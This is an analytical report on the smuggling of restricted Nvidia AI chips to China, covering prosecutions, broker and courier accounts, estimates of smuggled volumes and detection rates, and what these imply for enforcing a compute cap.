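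Prosecutors took at least two years and nine months, counting from the end of 2023, to bring charges, the longest known delay among the US cases in which chips reached China. The indictment cites bank records and emails, which investigators could have collected long after the shipments. What first led them to Earthmade is unknown.

Los Angeles prosecutors had made a similar accusation in August 2025 against two people connected with ALX Solutions, a company in nearby El Monte. They alleged that the company had used freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia to send advanced Nvidia chips to China without licenses.

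### The orders that failed

A week after announcing the Super Micro indictment in March 2026, US authorities charged three more people with trying to send the company's servers to China. None of the servers in the known orders appears to have left the manufacturer, so this case is the most encouraging evidence that sellers' own checks can work.

Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly began working together in May 2023. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged*, English ordered 750 servers that October for about $170 million, purportedly on behalf of a Thai company, and 600 of them contained controlled chips. A purchase order dated December 29, 2023, covered 232 servers costing $61.8 million. The seller was probably Super Micro, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, because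 the model number on the order matches one of its products. It is unclear whether the 232 servers were part of the first order or replaced it.

On January 26, 2024, the seller wrote that it was worried the servers would end up in China. It pointed out that the emails included Zheng's company, which was based in China, but not the Thai company supposedly buying the servers. The chip maker, probably Nvidia, also had doubts. The seller put the order on hold and refunded a partial payment.

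The group tried again with another Thai company in April 2024. CRN reports a request for 500 H100 chips, while Gerut reports an order for 500 servers, which could hold eight times as many chips. That deal failed too. Nvidia argues that the case shows its due diligence works, and for these orders the claim seems fair.

If CRN is right, Super Micro rejected a $62 million Thai order in early 2024 but went on to make far larger sales to Company-1. Company-1 allegedly had help from insiders, whereas English's group had to persuade the compliance staff from outside. A system that catches clumsy outsiders may do little against insiders, and the English case shows only how it handled outsiders.

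Authorities learned of the plan independently in early 2024, when someone sent the Bureau of Industry and Security an anonymous email with screenshots of the group's correspondence. Two years later, border officers stopped Kelly at Newark airport, searched his phone and found messages about routing the products through Thailand. Authorities arrested Zheng on March 22, 2026, and the other two surrendered on March 25. That was 29 months after the first order.

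CRN calls the charges indictments, but the Justice Department refers to criminal complaints, which come earlier in a case. Gerut likewise wrote in May 2026 that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

### Singapore's fraud charges

Singapore has used fraud law against chip diversion. In February 2025, its authorities charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would ultimately receive the machines. A false promise to a supplier can be an offense there even if prosecutors can't prove where the servers ended up.

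In November 2026, Singapore charged another executive, a Chinese national, over the purchase of 917 servers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* notes that the servers may have contained Nvidia accelerators. If each had held eight H100s, the 7,336 chips could have completed a run of 10^24 operations in about four days. The 917 servers are the largest lot among the cases here, though the charge may cover several purchases.

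Mint reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry has been investigating several companies, including Megaspeed and Super Micro, since February 2025 over possible false declarations. The ministry complained that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, and it repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help. Super Micro said it had been responsive.

That dispute points to a practical difficulty in enforcing a compute cap. Singapore could inspect a buyer's premises on its own territory, but it needed records from a seller in California to establish what the buyer had promised. Inspectors enforcing a cap would need direct access to manufacturers' sales records. Otherwise, the parties would have to settle such requests case by case while the chips were moved elsewhere.

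### The Keelung indictment

Taiwan both produces AI servers and serves as a transit point for them. On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than the H100. The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China, according to EconoTimes. It doesn't report what happened to the other 56, which may have been stopped, delivered elsewhere or held back.

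If each of the 74 servers held eight B300 chips, China received 592 chips. At the speed of H100s and 40% utilization, they could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about seven weeks. B300s are considerably faster than H100s, so the run would take less time.

Some of the nine defendants reportedly worked for the chip maker, according to Dent (2026), *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*. If that is correct, the case resembles the Super Micro allegations more than Hao Global's purchases, because the seller's staff would have known how the company checked its customers. Neither account gives the defendants' individual roles or pleas, or the dates of the shipments.

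### Lot sizes and points of exit

The table compares the cases whose lot sizes are known. "Exit" means the point at which the chips left their declared route or buyer. The last column gives the latest reported legal step.

| Case | Lots | Exit | How it came to light | First shipment to charge | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Houston | 60 baseboards sent; 32 stopped | Purchase by a shell buyer | Seizure at Atlanta; reason unknown | 11 months to guilty plea | Owner and company pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
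| Gong and Yuan, New York area | Batches of 23 to 60 baseboards | Purchase, then relabeling in a warehouse | Tip, May 2025 | 8 to 9 months from first "adapter" filing | Pleaded not guilty; trial postponed, June 2026 |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s in two shipments; 10 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Purchase by a shell buyer | Unknown | About 13 months | Four men charged, November 2025 |
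| Earthmade, Los Angeles area | One order of 27 servers; over $300 million in total | Transit through Malaysia and Singapore | Unknown | At least 2 years 9 months | Owner charged, September 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | 750 and 232 servers ordered; a later request for 500 chips or servers | None, orders failed | Seller's suspicions; anonymous tip | No shipment; 29 months from first order | Charged by complaint, March 2026 |
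| Singapore | 917 servers | Purchase, under suspected false declarations | Unknown | Unknown | Executive charged, November 2026 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nine people indicted, August 2026 |

The "23" in the second row comes from a bill of lading for 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group" sent to Hong Kong. Agents believe the pieces were Nvidia chips.

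In every case where the point of diversion is known, the chips were diverted at purchase or in transit. A typical lot was a few dozen to several hundred servers, or the equivalent in baseboards. Nobody is accused of taking servers out of a running data center. The buyers' side had arranged the diversion before the seller handed over the goods, and the false statements were about who would use them or where they were going.

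As long as sellers will deliver to a plausible company, buying chips through a shell company is easier than stealing installed servers. A shell buyer can order 60 baseboards as easily as three, and the false end-user certificate, bank transfers and freight booking cost about the same for either order. A thief in a data center would have to get past guards, would get only a few servers per trip, and would face an owner who wanted the machines back. This comparison could change under a compute cap, if new chips became scarce and sellers had to deliver only to declared sites.

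The sample is also skewed because the US cases come from agencies that investigate exports, which are likely to find export offenses. An owner who found three servers missing might tell the local police or an insurer instead, and the theft might never be linked to China. The absence of data-center thefts from this table is therefore only moderate evidence that they are rare.

Second-hand A100s are the most plausible exception to the pattern. If some of Janford's chips or the A100 servers in New Jersey had come from data centers, they would have left through sales of old equipment. The 50 loose H200s that agents stopped in the Janford case are an exception because the lot was small, enough to fill only about six servers.

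Sales of used equipment would matter under a compute cap because they give owners a lawful reason to remove working chips. A hundred small sites might replace their machines at different times, and inspectors would have to check the buyer and delivery for each sale. A single large site would also retire machines in stages, but its sales would involve one seller and one set of records. Dispersal would therefore make used-equipment sales harder to monitor unless the inspectorate had to approve every buyer and confirm that the chips had arrived.

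## Sales of a few chips at a time: couriers, brokers and the Chinese resale market

Evidence of smaller sales comes mostly from journalists who interviewed couriers and sellers. In the smallest known case, a 26-year-old Chinese student packed six Nvidia chips with his belongings and took them from Singapore to China in autumn 2023. The Wall Street Journal described his trip in July 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*. Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024) reports that he earned $600 for getting them through Singapore customs.

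The student and the brokers described below appear in press reports, not in known criminal cases, so no court has tested their accounts.

### What reporters saw and what sellers told them

The Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips and contacted 25 of them. Some offered whole eight-chip servers for around $300,000, and buyers could usually get their goods within weeks. According to Epoch AI, many sellers had dozens of chips to sell each month, but these volumes are the sellers' own figures, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate their supply.

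In August 2024, the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them. One trader showed reporters evidence of a shipment of more than 2,000 advanced chips, worth $103 million, from Hong Kong to mainland China that April, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*. Several traders also said that customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, though these smaller orders are supported only by the traders' statements.

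The best-documented report came from the Financial Times, which found in July 2025 that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in three months, citing sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge (Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* summarizes the report). Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, just over half of them B200s. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million of the total, so even the resale market had at least one very large dealer. Vendors advertised on TikTok and RedNote, a Chinese social media app, and offered testing and after-sales support, according to DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*.

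*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing for separate cards. CNAS calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable." Two sellers might also advertise the same stock, each planning to buy it from the other if a customer appeared.

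### Brokers with thousands of chips

Three brokers in Epoch AI's list handled far more chips than the student or a typical shop. Leslie Zhou allegedly moved about 2,000 with a resale value of $103 million, which matches the shipment that the New York Times trader documented. William, whose order prompted an on-site check by Nvidia, sold 2,400 for $120 million, and a broker called Mike sold 4,800 for about $230 million. They charged roughly $48,000 to $52,000 a chip, compared with the earlier estimate of $31,000 for an H100 at 2025 prices.

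William's customer, the appliance maker, wanted 300 servers with eight H100s each, according to The Information's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*. The broker arranged for the customer to set up a shell company in Malaysia that hid its link to the Chinese parent. The shell company could place an ordinary bulk order, so the broker didn't need to gather stray chips from data centers.

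### How the alleged cases divide by size

Epoch AI lists 12 cases of alleged diversion or missing chips from 2024 and 2025. Its rows add up to 158,600 chips, slightly more than its stated total of about 157,000. The shares in this table use the sum of the rows.

| Chips in the case | Cases | Combined chips | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 or more | Super Micro, Megaspeed | 130,000 | 82% | Indictment and one guilty plea; import records |
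| 1,000 to 10,000 | Aperia, Li Ming, Mike, William, Leslie Zhou, Hao Global, ALX Solutions | 28,200 | 18% | Guilty plea, criminal charges, press reports |
| Under 1,000 | Janford Realtor, a Shenzhen merchant, the student | 466 | 0.3% | Criminal charges, press reports |

The two smallest cases involved 66 chips, 60 held by the merchant and six by the student. All were older A100s, with the combined computing power of about 21 H100s. Super Micro and Megaspeed have a larger share by computing power (89%) than by number of chips, because many of their chips were newer models.

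The Aperia and Li Ming cases probably come from a single investigation. Epoch AI values their hardware at $250 million and $140 million, which add up to the $390 million that CNAS reports for the servers in Singapore's 2025 fraud case.

The two largest figures are the least certain. Megaspeed's 50,000 chips may be in storage, and prosecutors have valued only some of the servers that Company-1 allegedly sent to China, at $510 million. If Megaspeed diverted nothing and Company-1 sent only the servers that prosecutors valued, the total falls to about 45,000 chips, and the three smallest cases still account for only 1% of that total.

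### Why the list may undercount small sales

A company that orders 300 servers has to deal with manufacturers, freight firms and perhaps Nvidia's inspectors, and each may keep records that investigators can use. The student left hardly any trace, and the public knows about his trip because a newspaper found him. Assuming the record of huge schemes is complete, small lots could match their 130,000 chips if only one small-lot chip in 280 had come to light. That would be a large undercount, but nobody knows how many students have made the same trip.

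The list also groups chips by case, and a case can include several shipments, as Janford Realtor's did. A scheme that moved 5,000 chips in batches of 50 would appear in the table's middle row, although each batch might have looked like a small sale.

Small sellers may instead be reselling chips that somebody else diverted in bulk. The Financial Times counted sales over three months from May 2025, and the $510 million of Super Micro servers allegedly went to China at about the start of that period. Epoch AI thinks resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what manufacturers charge, which would make those servers worth roughly $765 million to $1 billion on the Chinese market. One scheme could therefore have supplied most of the sales the newspaper found.

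Super Micro's servers probably didn't account for all of the vendors' sales. Epoch AI notes that the newspaper repeatedly mentioned Super Micro's products, particularly in connection with Gate of the Era, but also mentioned servers from Dell and Asus. Adding the vendors' sales to the diversion cases would count some chips twice, and nobody has published the serial numbers that would show how many.

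### Whether small lots add up

If each of the Journal's 70 distributors sold three dozen different chips a month, together they would sell about 30,000 a year, slightly more than the total in all seven mid-sized cases. A market of small sellers could therefore handle a great many chips, whether they arrive in small lots or large ones. Epoch AI and CNAS both use vendor counts to estimate total smuggling, with very wide margins of error.

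A diverter under a strict cap would need far fewer chips. The earlier example required 325 H100s to finish a prohibited run in 90 days. Nine sellers with three dozen H100s each could nearly supply them, and a customer who ordered 250 at once could finish the run in about four months. Using couriers would be slower. Each load of six A100s equals about two H100s, so a diverter would need about 170 trips like the student's, for roughly $100,000 in fees. The fees would be trivial next to the price of the chips, but 170 people would know something about the scheme.

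Sellers can do much of this collecting for the buyer. CNAS found that most of the Chinese sellers interviewed in press reports work with several distributors, so one seller can fill an order that no single supplier could. The New Jersey warehouse seems to have done something similar for exporters.

Buyers of separate cards still need servers to hold them and, for a training cluster, fast network equipment, some of which US rules also restrict. Nvidia says it offers no service or repairs for restricted products. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, the lack of support may not matter for small research systems, but operators usually build clusters of thousands of chips with help from Nvidia's specialists. Vendors' after-sales service and Chinese businesses that repair Nvidia chips provide some of the missing support.

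### Universities that buy two, three or four chips

The smallest documented purchases inside China are by public institutions, which publish their tenders. C4ADS (2026) reported in September that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, enough to fill seven servers, for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Its fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), lists four A100s for a state-owned telecommunications institute, from a supplier that wasn't an authorized Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, to control a container terminal remotely.

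Buyers often include such chips in large contracts that cover many products, which C4ADS argues makes individual purchases harder for US regulators to detect. Small purchases don't show that the chips were smuggled two or four at a time, because a reseller could sell a consignment of 200 to 50 laboratories.

Reuters found similar lots in 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026. In October, Northwestern Polytechnical University, on the US Entity List since 2001, bought two H200s from a local supplier for about $123,000. The Insider's *Китайские военные университеты закупают запрещенные американские ИИ-чипы Nvidia в обход санкций США* also lists three H100s at Shenzhen University and four A800s at Beihang University. The record of the H200 purchase doesn't show how the supplier got the chips or whether anyone broke US rules, according to Financial Express' *China military-linked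 university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist*.

An H200 in China may have arrived legally under one of the recent US licenses. Those licenses didn't lift the separate restrictions on blacklisted universities, but a lawful importer might have resold the chips. Older chips could have entered before the controls took effect. Reuters examined purchases by ten Chinese buyers in early 2024 but couldn't determine whether the 11 little-known retailers that sold to them had used stock from before the rules tightened, according to Investor.bg's *Китай се е сдобил с наскоро ограничените за внос в страната чипове*.

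Military buyers also prefer small systems. Costello (2026), an analyst at the business-intelligence firm WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. About 500 of the records involved military units seeking Nvidia products between 2019 and 2025, a period that began before the controls. In *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*, Thubron reports that many records from the recent reviews point to a single eight-chip server or to rented computing power, but notes that the records don't prove that every attempted purchase succeeded.

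Private companies don't usually publish tenders, so these searches probably overstate the share of small academic buyers. The searches would have missed the appliance company that wanted 300 servers.

C4ADS also traced 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, or about the price of one H100 server. One Hong Kong importer, Profit New Limited, traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. If that trade is part of the $13.4 million, it makes up 65% of the total, and the average is misleading.

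Some of these shipments may be legitimate, because manufacturers send chips from Taiwan to plants in Vietnam for testing. But some declarations gave suspiciously round values or left out the weight and freight cost.

### Data centers in western China

At the other extreme, some developers planned very large clusters. Bloomberg found that local governments in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai had approved 39 data-center projects whose developers hoped to install about 115,000 H100s and H200s in total. They planned to put about 70% of that capacity in one compound in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. By June 2025, at least seven projects were under construction or had won contracts for AI computing services, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025).

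The best-described project belongs to Nyocor, an energy company from Tianjin. It planned to install 625 H100 servers, starting with 250, and to lease the first group to Infinigence AI, according to The Decoder's *China’s AI expansion in Xinjiang relies on Nvidia chips*. Infinigence would sell computing power to its own customers. Leasing gives small customers a reason to share one cluster instead of each buying a server.

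Filling those 250 servers would take eight orders of 250 chips. Supplying all 39 projects would take 460 such orders, or six or seven from each of the Journal's 70 distributors. A single scheme as large as the one alleged at Company-1 could supply more than two-thirds of the chips. Either route is arithmetically possible, and Bloomberg found no direct evidence of centralized purchasing.

It also did not find proof that the developers had obtained the chips. In 2025, people familiar with US investigations doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000, and two senior officials from the Biden administration put the number in China closer to 25,000. But Engadget, citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that by October 2026 US officials thought China had already smuggled 115,000 or more chips. That figure covers the whole country, and the western projects may have received few of those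 chips.

Second-hand hardware could become another source. Tom's Hardware said in 2025 that data centers around the world would soon replace many H100s with newer models, and that Chinese companies might try to buy the used chips. It knew of no evidence that they had tried.

### An open market inside China

Reselling restricted Nvidia chips inside China isn't illegal under Chinese law, so vendors can advertise on social media and universities can publish their contracts. Lenders accept the hardware too. In late 2025, a leasing firm owned by a local government agency in Shanghai lent 90 million yuan to Kezhan, a company at the Yangtze River Delta Project. Kezhan's loan documents described a server with GB200 chips, another Blackwell product, according to The Straits Times.

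In October 2025, Chinese customs officers began checking shipments at major ports for all high-end chips that breach US export rules, according to Outlook Business' *China Tightens the Screws on Nvidia's AI Chips Import*. Beijing wants companies to buy domestic chips. But officials often ignore gray-market imports, according to Tom's Hardware.

Diverters might not have such a market under a worldwide cap. If China joined the agreement and banned trade in undeclared chips, sellers could no longer openly advertise, sign ordinary contracts or offer repairs. Someone with three stolen servers would have to find a buyer privately, and each approach would risk exposure. A large covert project would be less affected, because it could arrange its own supply before anyone removed a chip. The trade would also be harder to study, since reporters found the vendors through their advertisements and C4ADS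 found the universities through their contracts.

Some lawful trade in small lots might survive under the draft treaty. A laboratory with four A100s could keep them, since they would be well under the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. But a person who bought 16 H100s from each of 21 owners would have 336 chips, enough for a prohibited run within 90 days. Connecting them in one cluster would trigger the declaration rule, though inspectors would first have to learn that the same person was buying from all 21 owners.

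## How often chip smuggling is detected, and by whom

Nobody has measured the share of smuggled AI chips that authorities or reporters discover. The usual figure, about a quarter, is an assumption Epoch AI made to estimate the total. The detection rate matters for the objection to dispersed sites because, if it is low, a large trade in small lots could go unnoticed.

### From known cases to a total

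Epoch estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's. Epoch used two methods for the estimate, one starting from chips leaving legitimate suppliers and the other from chips on sale in China.

The diversion-based estimate begins with the 12 alleged cases described earlier, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch leaves out known failed attempts, then discounts each case for the chance that the chips never reached China. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers reached China, because the indictment alleges that Company-1 diverted most of what it ordered. For Megaspeed, it uses a range of zero to 50,000 chips. Epoch applies a further discount,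 with a median of 80%, for allegations that are false or overstated.

Finally, Epoch divides the result by an assumed detection rate, with a median of 24.5%. It repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). The median result is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch's estimate of 530,000 chips and its 24.5% detection rate imply about 130,000 known chips that reached China, less than half of the 282,000 alleged. The other 400,000 are inferred from the detection rate. The table shows how the total changes if only that rate changes. The last column assumes every allegation is true.

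| Assumed detection rate | Total if 130,000 known H100-equivalents reached China | Total if all 282,000 did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 520,000 | 1.1 million |
| 60% | 220,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 | 350,000 |

Epoch gives the 90% range for the detection rate as 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a footnote. The discrepancy barely affects the median, but it does affect how little smuggling there could be. Epoch acknowledges that the evidence can't distinguish a 10% rate from an 80% rate.

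### The resale estimate and the blend

For the resale route, Epoch multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors and brokers whom reporters could find, which raises the total to about 146,000. Its published figure for 2024, which blends both routes, is 169,000.

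For 2025, Epoch widens the range to 20 to 200 vendors because fewer reporters counted vendors that year. It also allows for much larger sales per vendor from April to July, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20 and dealers as large as Gate of the Era were active. The resale-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

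The resale estimate doesn't use the 25% assumption, so it provides a rough check on that assumption. If 700,000 is right and about 130,000 were detected, the detection rate was 19%. The low end of the resale interval would imply a rate of 57%, and the high end 6%. The check is therefore consistent with almost all of Epoch's range.

Epoch blends the two routes by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. A weighted average of the two medians would be less than 615,000. The blended median is higher because both distributions have a long tail of very large values, so a large draw raises the average more than a small draw lowers it. Averaging also narrows the interval. The blend's lower bound of 290,000 is above that of either route, which is reasonable if the routes' errors are unrelated. The routes share five cases, but those make up only about 3% of the computing power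 on the diversion list.

Epoch also writes that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000. Its own model doesn't support that much confidence, because it leaves about a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

### What CNAS and ChinaTalk found

The other two public estimates are lower. CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. It modeled two pathways. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small quantities from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server makers and re-export some of the chips. The second pathway resembles what Megaspeed is suspected of doing. Neither pathway involves theft from someone else's data center.

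ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by adding a simulated 312,000 for 2025 to the CNAS figure of 140,000 for 2024.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | about 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch, diversion route | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
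| Epoch, resale route | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch, blend | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch and ChinaTalk are closer on the number of smuggled chips than on their computing power. For 2025, Epoch estimates 280,000 chips and ChinaTalk 216,000, but Epoch thinks about half were Blackwells, which are much faster than H100s. ChinaTalk also counts each chip from 2024 as one H100, whereas Epoch calculates that the mix CNAS assumed, which included many older A100s, was worth only about 103,000 H100s.

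The overlap between these intervals is weak corroboration, because ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS. The estimates also depend on which schemes have surfaced. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 before the Super Micro indictment and rose by 30% because of it, although the servers had allegedly gone to China the year before.

ChinaTalk also compared its figure for China's total computing power, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a separate estimate of how much China would need to train and serve its AI models, and the two nearly matched. But the total has a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, and more than a third of it is computing power rented abroad. The two figures could easily be this close even if the count of smuggled chips were off by several hundred thousand.

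### Where the 25% comes from

Epoch says in a footnote that the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) influenced its choice of rate. It thinks chip smuggling is easier to detect than other illicit trades, such as drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes past transactions. Its rate therefore includes chips that authorities learned about long after they were smuggled.

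The comparison with fraud fits a shell company that places orders for two years. The company leaves invoices, bank transfers and false end-user statements, so an investigator who finds one shipment can trace the others. The comparison fits a courier much less well. If airport staff had caught the student who carried six chips from Singapore, they would have found six chips and perhaps the name of the person who paid him.

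Epoch applies a single detection rate to all its cases, and none of Epoch, CNAS or ChinaTalk gives a rate by lot size, which is needed to judge whether small diversions escape notice more often than large ones. The overall rate could be 25% whether or not they do. The table applies invented detection rates to the earlier breakdown of Epoch's list by case size, assuming that every allegation is true.

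| Detection rate, 50,000 chips or more | Detection rate, 1,000 to 10,000 chips | Detection rate, under 1,000 chips | Overall rate | Share of all smuggled chips in the smallest cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 8% | 2% | 25% | 4% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.1% | 25% | 73% |

In the last row, small cases carry most of the trade and 999 of every 1,000 chips in them go unnoticed. That seems unlikely, because it would mean about 466,000 chips were smuggled in cases like the student's or Janford Realtor's. The middle row is more plausible, and in it small cases still carry about 23,000 chips, roughly 70 times the 325 H100s needed to complete a prohibited run in 90 days.

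Officials could estimate how much chip smuggling goes undetected by picking serial numbers at random from several years of sales to Southeast Asia and physically checking for each chip. Tax authorities can estimate evasion in a similar way, by auditing a random sample of returns. Comparing the share of missing chips with the cases already known would give a measured detection rate, and a large enough sample would show how that rate varied with order size. Nobody has published such a survey.

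### Malaysian and Chinese trade records

Customs statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on indictments or reporters. A server shipped from Malaysia to China should appear in both Malaysia's export records and China's import records. Epoch AI compared the two in September 2026. According to the summary in its *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

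Smugglers have good reason to create this kind of mismatch. They want the goods to look harmless when they leave Malaysia, but importing and reselling them doesn't break Chinese law, so the customer can describe them accurately on arrival.

The $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio Epoch uses for the Super Micro case, where it equates $2.5 billion of servers with about 141,000. That is more than the 130,000 known H100-equivalents that Epoch's diversion median implies, and the gap covers only one transit country. This supports the view that the known cases fall well short of the total.

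Epoch says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling, and trade records can disagree for innocent reasons. China may attribute a server to Malaysia because a factory there assembled it, even if the server traveled through Singapore or Hong Kong and Malaysia recorded it as an export there. Goods that pass through a free-trade zone may not appear as Malaysian exports at all. Some of the servers could also lack AI chips.

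How much of the gap known schemes explain depends on where the chips missing from Megaspeed's data centers went. If they all went from Malaysia to China, their estimated value of $1.7 billion would account for about half the gap, and authorities already know about them. If they are in storage, the other known schemes that may have used Malaysia would account for less than a third, and most of the gap would come from schemes that nobody has publicly identified.

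Trade data can also reveal small shipments. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a nongovernmental group, found six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies through Vietnam and Malaysia, worth $642,060 in total. The shipments averaged about $107,000, the price of three or four H100s. The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced averaged $268,000. Both groups depended on paperwork that named the chips. C4ADS writes that its findings "almost certainly understate" the trade, partly for that reason.

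Import figures alone are much weaker evidence of smuggling. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Legitimate demand could account for some of the increase, since Malaysia was building real data centers at the time and buyers were hurrying to beat the license requirement due in May.

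### Who found the known schemes

The table groups the cases by what is publicly known about how they surfaced. Some appear twice because more than one party noticed.

| How the scheme surfaced | Cases | Outcome for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tip from an informant | New Jersey warehouse; the orders by Zheng, Kelly and English | Agents removed the New Jersey goods; the orders had already failed |
| Seller's own checks | Zheng, Kelly and English; Super Micro's holds on Company-1 | Seller canceled the first; insiders allegedly got the holds lifted |
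| Stop by customs or export agents | Atlanta airport; Kuala Lumpur airport | Officers kept the goods |
| Reporters | The gap at Megaspeed; the student courier; brokers and vendors in China | None stopped |
| Serial number in loan filings | The 72-chip rack in Shanghai | Still in Shanghai when found |
| Trade and procurement records | Shipments found by C4ADS and All Eyes on Wagner | None stopped |
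| First lead unknown | Super Micro, Janford Realtor, Earthmade, Keelung, Singapore | Agents stopped two Janford shipments |

The cases whose detection method is unknown include Super Micro, so any ranking of these methods would be unreliable. The December 2025 inspection may have helped in that case, but no public account credits an official end-use check with uncovering a scheme. None of the cases began with a data-center owner reporting missing servers.

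Prosecutors have relied on undercover visits, phone searches, bank records and encrypted messages. Where the sequence is public, as in the New Jersey and Zheng cases, a tip pointed investigators to the suspects before they gathered this kind of evidence. A former senior bureau agent told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that investigators reconstruct cases from paperwork, end-use checks and knowledge of where chips move in the supply chain. Such work is better suited to explaining how a scheme operated than to discovering that one exists.

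Reporters have been unusually important in detecting chip smuggling, although US officials were already investigating Megaspeed when Bloomberg reported a discrepancy in its chip numbers. Epoch classes five of the 12 cases on its list as both diversion and resale, and those five might not be there if reporters had ignored the subject.

These methods differ in how well they would work on a small lot. Tips are less likely because fewer people know about the diversion. Two people with a van can move a small lot, while relabeling pallets takes a warehouse crew. Nvidia visited the site of William's customer because the order was worth $120 million, and an order for three servers would probably not have prompted a visit. Serial numbers work for lots of any size, provided that somebody records them where others can see them. Searches of trade records also work for small lots, but only if the shipper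 describes the goods truthfully.

To encourage tips, CNAS has proposed paying informants from the resulting penalties, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for fraud. The SEC's program had paid whistleblowers over $2.2 billion by 2024. CNAS's proposal fits the record, since the authorities received tips in two of the few cases where anyone has explained what they first knew.

### Chips that authorities stopped

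Public discussion often conflates detecting a diversion, intercepting the chips in transit and recovering them afterward. The Shanghai rack was detected but not intercepted or recovered. Gigabyte traced it to a Malaysian customer, but the company can do little more than stop supplying that customer if it confirms a breach, which The Rakyat Post reports it has promised to do.

Interceptions have been small. In 2024 and 2025, US agents stopped 32 baseboards in Atlanta, emptied the New Jersey warehouse and held two Janford shipments. If every board and server was full, and each of Janford's ten supercomputers held eight chips, the total was about 1,850 chips. Epoch's list of chips that allegedly got away has about 158,600, so agents are known to have stopped roughly one chip for every 86 on the list. The 1,850 chips equal about 0.4% of everything Epoch estimates was smuggled in those two years.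 Some interceptions are probably still secret, and they may include the 56 Keelung servers that prosecutors don't claim reached China.

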